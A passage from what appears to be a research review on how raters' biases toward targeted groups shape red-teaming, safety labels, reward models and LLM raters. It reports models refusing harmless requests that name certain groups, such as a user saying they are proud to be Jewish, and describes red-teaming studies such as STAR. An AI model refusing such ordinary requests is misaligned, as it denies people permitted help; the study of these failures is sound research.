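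Comparing how a group's members and outsiders rate attacks on that group mixes match effects with rater effects, as in the example of the two pictures. Older annotators labelled more posts as hateful in general, so seniors could flag more attacks on seniors without feeling any special sympathy for their own group. Shared experience may also affect how raters judge attacks on other groups. Transgender women, for instance, were more likely than other annotators to see hate in posts that attacked gay, lesbian or bisexual people.

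Giorgi and colleagues also report that annotators were more sensitive to attacks on disabled people than to attacks on migrant workers. The posts about each group were different, and the attacks on disabled people may have been worse, so the difference in sensitivity may not be due to which group was targeted.

### Two filters in red-teaming

The harms that red-teaming identifies depend on which groups testers choose to ask a model about and on how bad they or other raters judge its responses to be.

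In an invented example, a model insults group A in 20% of attempts to provoke it, and group B at the same rate. Testers make 500 attempts involving A and 100 involving B, which produce 100 insults against A and 20 against B. Raters flag 50% of the insults against A and 40% of those against B, so the developer records 50 failures for A and 8 for B. Most of that gap comes from the larger number of attempts involving A, so it would remain large even if the raters were unbiased.

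Several things can skew that choice. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) notes that in earlier projects most red-teamers were white, heterosexual and without disabilities, and that attacks often reflect the attackers' own experience. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) likewise links effective testing to testers' identities and experiences. Employers also influence the choice. According to *Organization Matters* (2025), a company's list of risks helps determine which groups of users its testers consider. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) argues that testing tends to cover risks that are easy to measure, relevant to regulation or already publicly controversial. A fake nude of a celebrity is more likely to cause controversy than one of a poor woman.

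STAR, a method that Weidinger and colleagues developed at Google DeepMind, takes much of this choice away from red-teamers. Each red-teamer received automatically generated instructions specifying which safety rule to make the model break, in what kind of use, and how aggressively to try. If the rule concerned hate speech or stereotypes, the instructions also named a randomly chosen group to target, defined by race, gender or both. The 225 red-teamers held 8,360 conversations with the model.

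The instructions strongly affected what people tested. Weidinger and colleagues sorted sampled conversations from several projects into 20 clusters by topic. Three clusters concerned racism, gender and racial bias, or hatred of demographic groups. They contained about 51% of the STAR conversations, but only 15% of those from an earlier project by the AI company Anthropic and 7% of those from a public event at the hacker convention DEF CON. The other projects gave testers more freedom, and they tended towards subjects such as crime and passwords.

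Testers can still find only what the instructions cover. STAR's instructions did not ask anyone to target poor people, disabled people or the elderly. A tester who believes poor people are less easily hurt may never think to check how a chatbot treats them, and randomly choosing a race and gender to target would not correct this.

### Matching raters to the target

STAR also changes who does the rating. Weidinger and colleagues normally assigned each conversation about a demographic group to two annotators from that group, who rated on a four-point scale whether the model had broken the rule and explained their ratings. If the two ratings differed by two or more points, a third member of the group read the explanations and added another rating, a step called arbitration. The researchers kept all three ratings, which preserved the disagreement in the data.

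To test the effect of matching annotators to the target group, Weidinger and colleagues gave some conversations to outsiders instead. Members of the target group said the model had broken the hate speech rule in 50% of cases, compared with 41% for outsiders. For stereotypes, the figures were 44% and 41%, and the difference was not significant. They also report a combined rate for outsiders, but they give it as 30% in one place and 39% in another, and neither is consistent with 41% for each rule.

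The hate speech result is better evidence of a match effect than a comparison with only one target group. The same person can be an insider for one conversation and an outsider for another, so strict and lenient raters should roughly balance out if the same mix of people fills both roles. However, only 17% of the conversations had ratings from both insiders and outsiders, so some of the gap could come from differences between the conversations each group saw.

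The annotators' explanations suggest why they disagreed. Group members were more likely to object when the model referred to their group indirectly or used a "positive" stereotype. Outsiders seemed more willing to excuse a conversation if the model had refused a request or added a disclaimer. But outsiders were sometimes stricter, particularly when a user said something offensive and the model didn't challenge it.

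Matching raters to the group a conversation is about makes it harder to compare results between groups. In STAR, Weidinger and colleagues conclude that the model was more likely to produce stereotypes about women of colour than about white men. But with matching, each group judges most of the conversations about itself. Since women and Black raters gave higher ratings in DIVE, part of the difference in STAR might come from the raters rather than the model. Having the same mixed panel rate every conversation would avoid this problem but lose the knowledge that matched raters are supposed to bring.

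Weidinger and colleagues also matched half of the red-teamers to the groups they were attacking. They expected members to know the stereotypes about their group and so make more realistic attacks. Members were not significantly more successful than outsiders at making the model break a rule.

STAR collected written reasons from annotators and had arbitrators review disagreements, a practice that Wang, Díaz and colleagues described as still unusual in 2025. For *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul to try to make language models produce stereotypes about people like themselves. Many Koreans regard people from these universities as inferior to those from prestigious universities in the capital. The participants drew on their experiences of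 discrimination to test the models, and many felt they were protecting others, but the work also caused stress and negative thoughts about their own group. Nobody from outside the group took part, so the study can't show whether members find more failures than outsiders or rate them differently.

Very little is known about how the targeted group affects red-teamers' ratings. None of these studies had red-teamers rate the same harmful response about two different targets. STAR's red-teamers were randomly assigned targets and judged whether the model had broken a rule, but the model's responses differed between targets. It is also unclear whether red-teamers try harder to elicit harmful responses about some groups than others. A red-teamer who gave up after two attempts for one group and ten for another would create a difference in the harms recorded for each group, even without rating any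 responses.

### Are affected groups' ratings more accurate?

Weidinger and colleagues treat experience of discrimination as a form of expertise, much like a doctor's knowledge of medicine. This is plausible when a rating depends on knowing what a phrase means or how people use it. An outsider who doesn't recognise a coded insult will rate it too low, and one who doesn't know that a group has reclaimed a slur may rate it too high.

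In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) treat the target group's labels as the correct ones. Their 828 American annotators rated how toxic 6,822 machine-generated posts would be to the group each post was about. Three raters from that group and three from outside it labeled each post, and the two sets of labels disagreed on 27.5% of posts. The paper's terms for these disagreements assume that the group's members were right. It uses "missed harm" for cases where only members saw harm and "amplified harm" for cases where only outsiders did.

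Outsiders gave higher ratings than members did to posts about Black people, women and LGBTQ+ people, and lower ratings to posts about Asian people. In STAR, by contrast, members flagged more hate speech than outsiders did. So members are not always more sensitive than outsiders, and a developer can't assume that the higher of two ratings comes from the better-informed rater. Kim, Lim and colleagues cite members' higher ratings in red-teaming as evidence of expertise, but members would also give higher ratings if they were overestimating the harm.

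Some of the conflict may arise because Suvarna and colleagues asked how a post would affect the group, while STAR asked whether a model had broken a rule. Some of the 27.5% is probably noise. Agreement between raters was modest, so two panels of three people from the same group would often disagree too.

Members of the same group also disagree with one another. Seven of the 23 Black raters in Homan and colleagues' example did not call the conversation about the lynching tree unsafe. Rastogi and colleagues found that Black raters from Generation Z agreed with one another 39% more than with outsiders, but for Black raters overall the difference was only 12%. East Asian raters agreed with outsiders about as much as with one another. Three raters from a group may therefore represent the group's views poorly.

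Professional expertise doesn't remove disagreement either. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), specialists who tested the safety of mental health AI disagreed because they worked from different frameworks and norms. A second psychiatrist's rating may not correct the first one's mistake if the two disagree about what good care is.

The thick skin bias is a clearer case of people misjudging a group they belong to. Cheek and Shafir's poorer participants applied it to other poor people but not to themselves. Asking poor raters how they themselves would feel about a fake nude might therefore give a better answer than asking how another poor person would feel.

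Researchers could test some of this by showing an output to a large new sample from the group it concerns, asking how upset each person is, and checking whether group members or outsiders had predicted the reactions more accurately. None of these studies had such a measure, and Giorgi and colleagues state that they have no correct labels to compare annotators with.

The test would not settle how seriously a developer should take a given amount of distress, or what the developer should do when only half of a group is offended. On those questions, the affected group's view is one perspective among several, although it may deserve extra weight. Weidinger and colleagues argue that affected communities should have priority in judging offences against them because their judgment is more legitimate, whether or not it is more accurate. A developer who accepts this would follow their ratings even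 if outsiders predicted distress equally well.

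## What biased ratings do to safety datasets and reward models

Developers turn ratings into labels, use the labels to train filters and reward models, and use the reward models to train the systems that people talk to. A target effect in the ratings can disappear, survive or grow, depending on how developers use the ratings at each step. Examples with invented numbers can show when each happens. The evidence on real models comes from AI systems trained on human judgments, but almost none of those judgments were severity ratings.

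### Cutoffs

Suppose two groups suffer equally severe harms, with severity in each group following a bell curve with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1. A developer labels a harm "severe" if raters score it above 4, then trains a filter on those labels. The raters score harms to the first group accurately but score harms to the second group 0.3 points too low.

The cutoff is 1 standard deviation above the first group's average rating, and 15.9% of a bell curve lies beyond that point. The second group's average is 2.7, so the cutoff is 1.3 standard deviations above it, and only 9.7% of the curve lies beyond that point. The second group's average is 10% lower than the first's, but the group loses 39% of its severe cases.

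The table shows what share of a group's harms would get the label at other cutoffs, and when ratings are too high instead of too low.

| Cutoff | Ratings 0.3 too low | Accurate ratings | Ratings 0.3 too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 38.2% | 50.0% | 61.8% |
| 4 | 9.7% | 15.9% | 24.2% |
| 5 | 1.1% | 2.3% | 4.5% |

When ratings are 0.3 points too low, the group loses about a quarter of its labels if the cutoff is 3 and more than half if it is 5. A target effect that looks small in the averages can therefore matter a lot for a label that developers reserve for the worst harms.

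In this example, the harms that lose the label all have a true severity between 4 and 4.3, so the worst cases keep it. This assumes that the raters subtract the same amount from every case and that their ratings contain no noise. The gaps in earlier sections can't be used directly in this calculation, because researchers mostly divided them by the spread of ratings between people, whereas this example uses the spread of severity between cases.

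A filter trained on these labels would learn to treat harms to the second group as severe only at about 4.3 or above. The developer might never notice if the same raters also label the test cases, because the filter's mistakes will match theirs and count as correct.

### Comparing two responses

Reward models usually learn from choices between two responses, not from cutoffs. The formula from the first section, known as the Bradley-Terry model, gives the chance that raters prefer response y₁ to response y₂:

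P(raters prefer y₁ to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where x is the prompt and r is the reward. Only the difference between the two rewards matters.

Suppose a user asks for a joke about a particular poor woman, and both responses would hurt her. The milder joke does 1 point of harm and the crueller one does 3. Assume raters care only about harm, and each point of harm lowers the reward by 1. The table shows how often raters would choose the milder joke.

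| What raters do | Harm they see (milder / crueller) | Gap | Choose the milder joke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge both accurately | 1.0 / 3.0 | 2.0 | 88% |
| Take 0.3 points off both | 0.7 / 2.7 | 2.0 | 88% |
| Take 20% off both | 0.8 / 2.4 | 1.6 | 83% |

A constant target effect cancels out when raters compare two jokes, because it lowers both severity ratings equally. A proportional effect lowers the crueller joke's rating more, so raters choose that joke 17% of the time instead of 12%, and the reward model learns too small a difference between the jokes. The average gaps in earlier sections can't show whether people apply a constant or a proportional discount.

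The constant discount cancels only if both responses hurt a member of the group whose harms raters discount. If the safer response is a refusal, it causes no harm, so the discount lowers only the other response's severity rating. A discount of 0.3 points then shrinks the gap between the two from 2.0 to 1.7, and raters choose the refusal 85% of the time instead of 88%.

Raters often have to choose between two harmful responses. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024) audited Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, which developers have used to train more than 200 models. In its "harmless" part, crowdworkers tried to provoke a model and then marked which of two responses was more harmful. Chehbouni and colleagues read about 4,200 of the responses judged less harmful. They found that 43.7% were still harmful, and that the crowdworkers had picked them only because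 the alternative was worse. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model had failed to give a useful answer, for example by repeating the question or producing nonsense.

The dataset also contains no severity labels, so a question about what to spell in alphabet soup has the same weight in training as one about a violent crime. Raters who take some kinds of harm less seriously can therefore affect a model trained on it only through the responses they pick.

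### How optimization enlarges a small gap

The two responses may also hurt different people. Suppose a user asks for an offensive joke without naming a target. One response insults group A and the other insults group B equally badly, but raters take insults to B slightly less seriously. The reward model learns to score the insult to B 0.3 points higher. Since σ(0.3) is 0.57, this gap corresponds to raters choosing the insult to B in 57% of comparisons.

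The developer then trains a language model to produce responses with high rewards. To stop it from changing too much, the developer subtracts a penalty, so the training aims to maximise

average reward − 0.1 × KL divergence.

The KL divergence measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the original model's. The number in front of it, 0.1, is the KL coefficient, and a smaller coefficient allows bigger changes. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the formula for the best possible model under such a penalty. In this example, it becomes

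new probability = original probability × exp(reward / 0.1) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities of all responses to the prompt add up to 1. Z is the same for both insults, so it cancels when one probability is divided by the other:

new odds = original odds × exp(0.3 / 0.1) = original odds × 20.

If the original model was equally likely to produce either insult, the new one produces the insult to B 20 times as often as the insult to A. The raters' odds were only 57 to 43, or about 1.35 to 1, but a coefficient of 0.1 raises those odds to the tenth power. A coefficient of 1 would have left them unchanged. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) analyses this kind of distortion and calls the extreme case preference collapse, where the preferences of a minority of raters have almost no effect on the trained model.

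The calculation assumes that training finds the best possible model and that the two rewards differ only because of the target effect. Real training usually stops well short of the optimum. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used a coefficient of 0.001, which would make the odds in this example a 131-digit number.

The bias would also matter less if the model had a good alternative to both insults. If it could refuse, and the refusal scored 2 points more than the insult to B, the same formula would favour the refusal by almost 500 million to one. The ratio between the insults would still be 20 to 1, but users would hardly ever see either. The amplified bias does the most damage when every likely response hurts someone, or when the reward model barely distinguishes safe responses from harmful ones.

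### Early evidence from hate speech classifiers

The older evidence comes from models that classify posts or comments and are far smaller than current language models. In *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes*, Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues (2021) began by studying how people label posts. They asked 857 Americans to rate eight groups, including immigrants, Muslims and women, on traits such as friendliness and intelligence, and then to decide which of 56 social media posts about these groups were hate speech.

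Participants labelled about 3% more of the posts about a group as hate speech for each extra point they gave the group for intelligence on an 8-point scale, or about 23% more between the bottom and the top of the scale. Their ratings of the group's warmth made no significant difference. This looks like a target effect whose size depends on what the rater thinks of the target. But the result is a correlation, and people who consider a group intelligent may differ from others in ways that also affect their labels, such as their politics.

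The pattern reversed among trained annotators. Eighteen research assistants had labelled 27,665 posts from the social network Gab. This time, Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues measured stereotypes from language, by calculating how similarly people use a group's name and words about competence or warmth. The assistants were less likely to label posts as hate speech when they were about groups whose names were more closely associated with competence. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues suggest that the assistants were watching for attacks on the usual targets of hate. The posts about those targets may also have been more hateful.

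Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues then trained a classifier on the assistants' majority labels, repeating this 100 times with different random samples of the posts. On posts it had not seen, the classifier flagged more harmless posts and missed more hateful ones about groups whose names had colder or less competent associations. The size of the effect is hard to judge, because they report about 20% fewer false alarms for each extra point of competence, but the highest competence score in their previous study was only 0.22. Unless they rescaled the scores, the difference between real groups would be much smaller than 20%.

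They conclude that classifiers learn human-like biases. The results don't show that the classifier learned them from the annotators, because an "error" here meant disagreeing with the annotators' majority label. If most annotators missed an insult and the classifier did too, the classifier was counted as correct. It may have made more errors for some groups because the annotators' labels for those groups were less consistent. It could also have picked up stereotypes from the large amounts of text used to train the language model it was built on.

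In *Whose Preferences?*, Agis Lerner, Ash and colleagues (2024) asked people more directly whether the target should matter. They showed 1,000 annotators pairs of comments, many of them toxic, that said much the same thing about different groups, and asked whether it would be unfair for a moderator to delete only one. The annotators were less willing to accept different treatment when the comments mentioned different genders than when they mentioned different races.

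Agis Lerner and colleagues then trained separate classifiers on the labels of different groups of annotators. A classifier trained on men's labels predicted women's answers with 62.7% accuracy, compared with 62.0% for one trained on women's labels and 50% for guessing. The choice of annotators affected the classifiers' accuracy, but training on a group's labels did not necessarily make a classifier better at predicting that group's answers. The labels were annotators' guesses about what the average American would say, which may have hidden some of their own views.

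### How reward models score identity groups

Reward models affect far more of what current AI systems do than these classifiers did, but companies rarely publish them. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) tested ten publicly available ones. Each model scored every word, word fragment and symbol in its vocabulary as a response to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In the two models the paper describes in most detail, words such as "love" and "freedom" scored highest. One of these models gave its lowest scores to slurs and words for violence, but "blacks" was also near the bottom. In the other, "homosexuals" had the second-lowest score.

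Christian and colleagues then compared the models' rankings with people's. On the website EloEverything, 12,515 users had made 1.8 million choices between pairs of people, things and concepts, each time picking the one they ranked higher. Their choices placed "Black people" about 203rd out of more than 7,000 items, while the reward models ranked it 6,591st on average.

Christian and colleagues suspect that this is a side effect of training models to be harmless. If a group's name appears mostly in responses that raters rejected, a reward model may learn to penalize the name itself. Two of their other results fit this explanation. "Human sexual activity" ranked 45th among the website's users but 5,913th among the models, which suggests that the models give low scores to sensitive topics in general. In a test of longer answers with one model, "Jews" appeared in some of the lowest-scoring answers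 to both the question of what the greatest thing ever is and the question of what the worst thing is. If the model had learned that Jews are bad, the word should have scored well as an answer to the second question.

The low scores are therefore real, but they are not evidence that raters took harm to these groups lightly. They may come from raters who took that harm seriously and rejected every racist response. The comparison with people is also rough, because the website's users were volunteers who could see pictures of what they were ranking.

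Other tests keep the content the same and change who it involves. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* adds a sentence such as "I am a woman" or "I am a man" to the start of identical responses. Demir and colleagues cite it as showing that such sentences shift the scores. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) compares scores for pictures of faces that differ in race and gender, and finds gaps throughout the reward models it covers. The gaps were largest for occupations, but some of the largest racial gaps involved words such as "thug" and "terrorist".

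Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested seven reward models on questions that invite a stereotype. In one, a Christian and a Muslim flee the scene of a bombing, and the model scores three answers to who planted the bomb: the Christian, the Muslim, or unknown. The models showed stereotypes, but not all the same ones. They were more consistent in whose opinions they matched. When Elle compared their scores with American opinion surveys, they were closest to the views of people from the South with less formal education. This comparison covers whose views the models reflect, not whom they harm.

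### From a biased reward model to a biased language model

Demir and colleagues traced a bias from a reward model to the language model trained with it. They wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in race or gender and selected those where the difference shouldn't affect the answer, such as a request for cooking instructions from a Black or a white user. They then had the Skywork reward model score the same response under both prompts.

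| | White compared with Black | Male compared with female |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference in score | +0.24 | +0.24 |
| Comparisons in which the white or male prompt scored higher | 69% | 74% |
| Bonus for a response written for the same prompt | 0.09 | 0.15 |

The average difference of 0.24 has no effect on this kind of training, because the training compares responses only with other responses to the same prompt, and all of them get the same 0.24. A constant target effect cancelled for the same reason in the example of the two jokes.

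The bonus in the last row does not cancel. Responses written for white prompts scored 0.33 higher under the white prompt than under the Black one, while responses written for Black prompts scored only 0.15 higher under the white prompt. So apart from its general preference for white and male prompts, the reward model slightly favoured responses paired with the prompts they were written for. A language model can therefore earn more reward by tailoring its answer to the user's race or gender, even when neither is relevant.

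To test this, Demir and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model only on conversations that mention no people. At first it treated the groups almost alike, though it wasn't very helpful. They then trained it with the Skywork reward model for 1,000 steps. It became more helpful, but its answers to yes-or-no questions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, came to depend more on race and gender. Three other language models used as judges also found more irrelevant comments about race and gender, and more differences in tone and in how capable the answers implied a person was.

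This is good evidence that ordinary training can amplify a bias that starts in a reward model. But the people in these prompts were mostly asking for help or advice, and were not victims whose suffering someone had to rate. The experiment also doesn't show how the reward model became biased.

### Tracing the bias back to raters

Bias in a reward model can come from its raters, but it may also come from the language model it was built on. Christian and colleagues (2026) built reward models from Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, using the same human preferences and settings. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever, the Llama version ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher, while the Gemma version favored words about relationships, such as "friends". The two original language models already differed in this way.

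More human data reduced the difference but did not reliably remove it. The difference remained after training on 77,000 comparisons. About 100,000 comparisons from another dataset made it small, but a third model, Qwen, still differed from the other two after that many. Christian and colleagues tested words about values, not groups of people, but stereotypes about groups could carry over from the original model in the same way, and careful raters would not necessarily correct them.

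A low score for a group could therefore mean that raters discounted harm to it, that its name appeared mostly in rejected responses, or that the original language model already had the association. Researchers could tell these apart by training two copies of the same model on the same responses, which none of these studies did. One copy would learn from the raters' actual choices and the other from choices altered to include a known target effect. Any difference in how the two copies treated the groups would then have to come from the altered choices.

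### Needless refusals

A target effect can also make ratings too high. In the example with the cutoff of 4, ratings that are 0.3 points too high would raise the share of a group's harms labelled severe from 15.9% to 24.2%. About a third of the cases labelled severe would not deserve the label. A model trained on these labels to refuse requests would refuse some acceptable requests about that group, and the people most likely to make those requests are often members of the group.

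Chehbouni and colleagues found that models trained on the Helpful and Harmless dataset refused otherwise identical prompts at very different rates depending on the group named. They trained the models with direct preference optimization, which learns from raters' choices without a separate reward model, and used a coefficient of 0.1, as in the example of the two insults. A model based on GPT-2 refused 92% of the safe prompts that named African Americans, 88% of those that named Hispanic people, and only 20% of those that named "older" people.

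A possible explanation is that words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the dataset's "harmless" part, where crowdworkers were trying to provoke the model, while "old" and "young" appear more often in the "helpful" part. Chehbouni and colleagues removed every example whose prompt contained one of 50 such words and retrained the models. The GPT-2 model then refused fewer safe prompts for almost every group. On a more general test, refusals of safe prompts fell from 34% to 23% for the GPT-2 model and from 26% to 21% for a second model, but rose from 16% to 17% for a third.

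Because the researchers changed the training data themselves, this is stronger evidence about causes than a correlation. But they removed whole examples, so the result can't show how much of the effect came from the raters' choices, how often each group appeared, or what the crowdworkers had asked. Some of the improvement also came from the GPT-2 model becoming less cautious overall, since its refusal rate on unsafe prompts fell from 61% to 49%.

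A model can learn to refuse needlessly even when no ratings are inflated. If most prompts that mention African Americans are attempts to get racist answers, raters can correctly prefer the safer response every time, and the model may still learn to refuse any prompt that mentions them. Better ratings alone would not solve this, and the dataset would also need ordinary, harmless requests about African Americans.

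More recent models still refuse unevenly. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) audited 21 open-weight language models. On a test of statements about different groups, Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.3% of the harmless prompts about Jewish people and 11.5% of those about Latinos, compared with 8.6% of harmless prompts overall. A related model refused to respond to a user who wrote only that they loved their people and were proud to be Jewish.

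Other groups got too little protection. Airavata, a model from India, gave harmful responses to 9.0% of hostile prompts about people with mental disabilities, about twice its overall rate of 4.2%. Al Hasan and Biswas suggest that safety datasets contain many examples of attacks on prominent racial and religious groups but few on disabled people. They say they can't confirm this from the models' behaviour. The prompts also differed between groups, so some may have been harder to judge.

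Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful responses to 0.19% of hostile prompts about Jewish people, compared with 0.11% of hostile prompts overall. If the model were simply more cautious about Jewish people, the first rate should have been lower, so the results don't clearly show that raters overrate harm to Jewish people and underrate harm to disabled people. These rates are tiny and depend heavily on the judge. A second language model used as a judge put the overall rate at 1.12%. If the pattern is real, the model is worse at telling hostile prompts from harmless ones when they concern Jewish people, much as triage nurses both undertriaged and overtriaged Black patients more often. Shifting every rating for the group up or down would then reduce one kind of error and increase the other.

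## Language models as severity raters

Human ratings reach AI systems through training data, but many developers now use a language model as the rater, as the MIT tracker does with incident reports. Recruiting people is slow and expensive, particularly if a developer wants raters from every group that a dataset mentions. LLM raters may copy the target effects found in people, shrink them, or replace them with others, and the bias in their ratings depends on which they do.

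### Why a model can beat a small panel

Models cost less than human raters, and Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Fallback to Frontline* that models can also be more accurate. For each of 120 online comments, they had ratings from at least 50 members of a group (women, men or non-binary people), which showed what share of that group found the comment toxic. They then asked models and other people to guess that share. A single guess from a GPT model was closer than a single person's guess. For women, the model's guess was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own ratings.

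A model can meet that standard and still make large errors. Suppose half of all women find a comment toxic. One woman's yes or no is then 50 percentage points from the true share, and the average of n women's answers is typically off by 50/√n points, or 25 points for four women. A model that is wrong by 25 points every time does as well as four women by this measure. Averaging more women's answers reduces their error, but the model may make the same error every time.

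If one model rates every case, comparing targets cancels its rater effect but not its target effect. Opposite biases in a human panel can partly offset each other, as they did among Hoffman and colleagues' medical trainees, but a single model has no other raters to offset its bias. Amin and colleagues found that averaging models from different families reduced the error only modestly.

Developers often check an LLM rater by its correlation with people. In *UtilityBench* (2026), 25 people and a set of LLM raters ranked 1,500 cases by how severe the consequences were, and the rank correlation between people and models was 0.71, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Such a correlation is a poor test for target effects. If half the victims were poor and severity had a standard deviation of 20 points, a model that matched people perfectly except for taking 8 points off every case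 with a poor victim would still correlate with them at 0.98. If people already took off those 8 points, a model that correlated perfectly with them would have copied their bias.

### Changing only the victim

Experiments that vary only the victim avoid this problem. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, ran one with 17 models. The models read medical cases, such as a patient pacing the room with pain from a kidney stone, and rated the patient's pain from 0 to 10. Young and Matthews varied only the patient's race and sex, which they either stated or implied with a name such as Emily Walsh or Lakisha Washington.

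Young and Matthews detected no racial or sex difference in the pain ratings. For 50 cases written by a clinician, they could rule out an average gap of more than a quarter of a point in 237 of 238 comparisons with a white man. They would therefore have detected a gap of half a point, like the one among Hoffman and colleagues' trainees with many false beliefs. The results for painkillers are less certain, because in the first of their two studies they could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in how often models recommended strong opioids.

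Older models did worse in research that Young and Matthews cite, where GPT-2 and GPT-3 treated patients differently by race and gender in the same set of clinician-written cases. Developers have since trained models to be careful about race, which may explain the improvement, though the study didn't test this.

The results varied far more by model than by patient. The white male patient got the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the model and its settings. A hospital that switched models could therefore change its patients' treatment by much more than any racial gap in the study.

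None of these cases varied the patient's income, so the models may still have the thick skin bias. The closest evidence is an audit, cited by Young and Matthews, of triage by language models. In that audit, homelessness, psychiatric history and substance use changed patients' priority in harmful ways, while race, language and insurance did not. Repeating the Jordan studies with language models as raters would be inexpensive and would test for the bias directly.

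Models can show a gender gap in the same direction as people. *When the Top Answer Decides* (Havinga, 2026) tested six "decision models", language models that pick from a fixed list of answers so that other software can act on the choice. The models rated from 1 to 7 how acceptable it would be to insult, harass, abuse or torture someone to prevent a disaster. All six gave higher ratings when the victim was a man. For harassment to stop a nuclear apocalypse, the gap was 1.69 points for a model called Jev and 2.76 for one from Perplexity.

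When there was no disaster to prevent, the gaps for harassment, abuse and torture almost disappeared (0.22 points at most), although four models still rated insulting a woman as clearly worse than insulting a man. Havinga notes that people show a similar asymmetry. But these ratings measure whether an act is justified, not how much it hurts, so the gap on a severity scale could be quite different.

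Havinga also found that the way software reads a model's answer can enlarge a gap. A decision model gives each possible answer a probability, and software usually acts on the most probable one. Jev's gap was 1.69 points in its average ratings but 4.5 points in its most probable answers. The same could happen with incident reports. Suppose a model gives "moderate" a probability of 51% and "minor" 49% when the victim is rich, and the reverse when she is poor. The two judgments are almost identical, but a database that keeps only the most probable answer would put the cases in different categories.

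### Hate speech against different groups

*Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) compared models with people across many more target groups. Nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 70B, answered ten questions about each of 5,990 social media comments, such as whether it was insulting or dehumanising. The comments targeted 14 groups defined by gender, race, religion or sexuality. People had already answered the same questions, and a statistical model had turned their answers into a hatefulness score for each comment.

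On a smaller set of 70 comments, all nine models had a lower threshold than the median person for calling a comment hateful. Sachdeva and Boudol then applied differential rater functioning to the full set to test whether a rater's threshold shifts for one kind of target.

They report each shift as an odds ratio. The odds of an answer are the chance that a rater gives it divided by the chance that the rater gives the alternative. A model that is equally likely to choose "agree" or "strongly agree" has odds of 1. The odds ratio is the number by which a target group divides the odds of the more hateful answer, so a ratio of 1 means that the group makes no difference. With a ratio of 1.25, odds of 1 would fall to 0.8, and the model would choose "strongly agree" 44% of the time instead of 50%. With a ratio of 0.8, it would do so 56% of the time. (These ratios are invented.)

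Nine models and 14 groups give 126 odds ratios, of which 82 differed significantly from 1. Even with a loose significance cut-off of 0.1, chance would produce only about 13. All nine models had lower thresholds for comments targeting Muslims, meaning that such comments could be milder and still get the same answer. Most models also had lower thresholds for comments targeting Jewish people. Thresholds were mostly higher for comments targeting gay people. For comments targeting Black people, the more capable models generally had higher thresholds and the less capable ones had lower thresholds.

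These results can't show whether the models or the people are biased, because human ratings set the scale. If people underrate attacks on Muslims, the scores for those comments will be too low, and an unbiased model will appear too quick to call them hateful. The method can also miss a bias that a model shares with the human raters. If both underrate attacks on gay people by the same amount, the model's odds ratio is 1, which indicates no bias.

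The comments about each group also differed in ways other than their target. For example, attacks on gay people might more often use words that some gay people have reclaimed, and models may interpret those words differently from human raters. Still, 82 significant shifts are hard to explain if models simply copy human target effects. The models seem to add to those effects or replace them, and not always in the same direction.

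The layout of the prompt also affects ratings. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order of the ten questions, four of the models became significantly less likely to choose the more hateful answers, with odds ratios between 1.31 and 1.84.

### Stereotypes about money and about gender

In *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) had 23 models write roughly 650,000 short stories in ten languages. They found 1,580 pairs of traits that appeared together unusually often, such as low income and little education. The same models and a panel of 247 people in the UK then rated, from 1 to 5, how strongly they agreed that each pair reinforces a harmful stereotype.

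The rank correlation between the average human and model ratings was 0.62. Some of the shortfall from 1 must be noise, since only about eight people rated each pair. Le Jeune and colleagues report that people and models agreed 77% of the time on the simpler question of whether a pair was harmful or benign. A model that called every pair benign would have agreed with people more often, about 85% of the time, because people classed only about 15% of the pairs as harmful.

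Models rated stereotypes about income, education, age and six other traits as 0.13 to 0.31 points less harmful than people did, and stereotypes about gender as 0.12 points more harmful. Models gave ratings about 0.11 points lower overall, a rater effect that explains part of the lower ratings. After adjusting for it, models' ratings were 0.02 to 0.20 points lower than people's for those nine traits and 0.23 points higher for gender, which would be about 6 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

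These differences don't isolate the effect of the target group, because a stereotype about poor people and a stereotype about women also differ in content. Each pair also counts towards both of its traits, so pairing high income with being Jewish affects the figures for both income and religion. The human panel was about 90% white, so it may itself have underrated some stereotypes. Le Jeune and colleagues treat its ratings as a reference point rather than as the moral truth.

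In an online summary, Le Jeune and colleagues say the pattern suggests that alignment training, which teaches models to be helpful and avoid harm, has made them oversensitive about gender and relatively insensitive to stereotypes about class. This is plausible, but their data can't show it because they tested only finished models. The pattern appeared in models from many companies, which could mean that the companies align their models in similar ways. But the companies also train their models on much of the same text. If people write more about sexism than about class prejudice, models could pick up the pattern before alignment training begins. Testing this would require comparing the same models before and after alignment training.

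Whatever the cause, a developer who replaced one company's model with another's would probably keep much of the gap.

### Asking a model to answer as someone else

Some developers try to recover the views of different groups by telling a model to answer as, say, a Black woman. If this worked, they could imitate a balanced panel without recruiting one. Giorgi and colleagues, who had studied how people label hate speech, gave a model called Solar the demographic profile of each human annotator and had it label the same posts.

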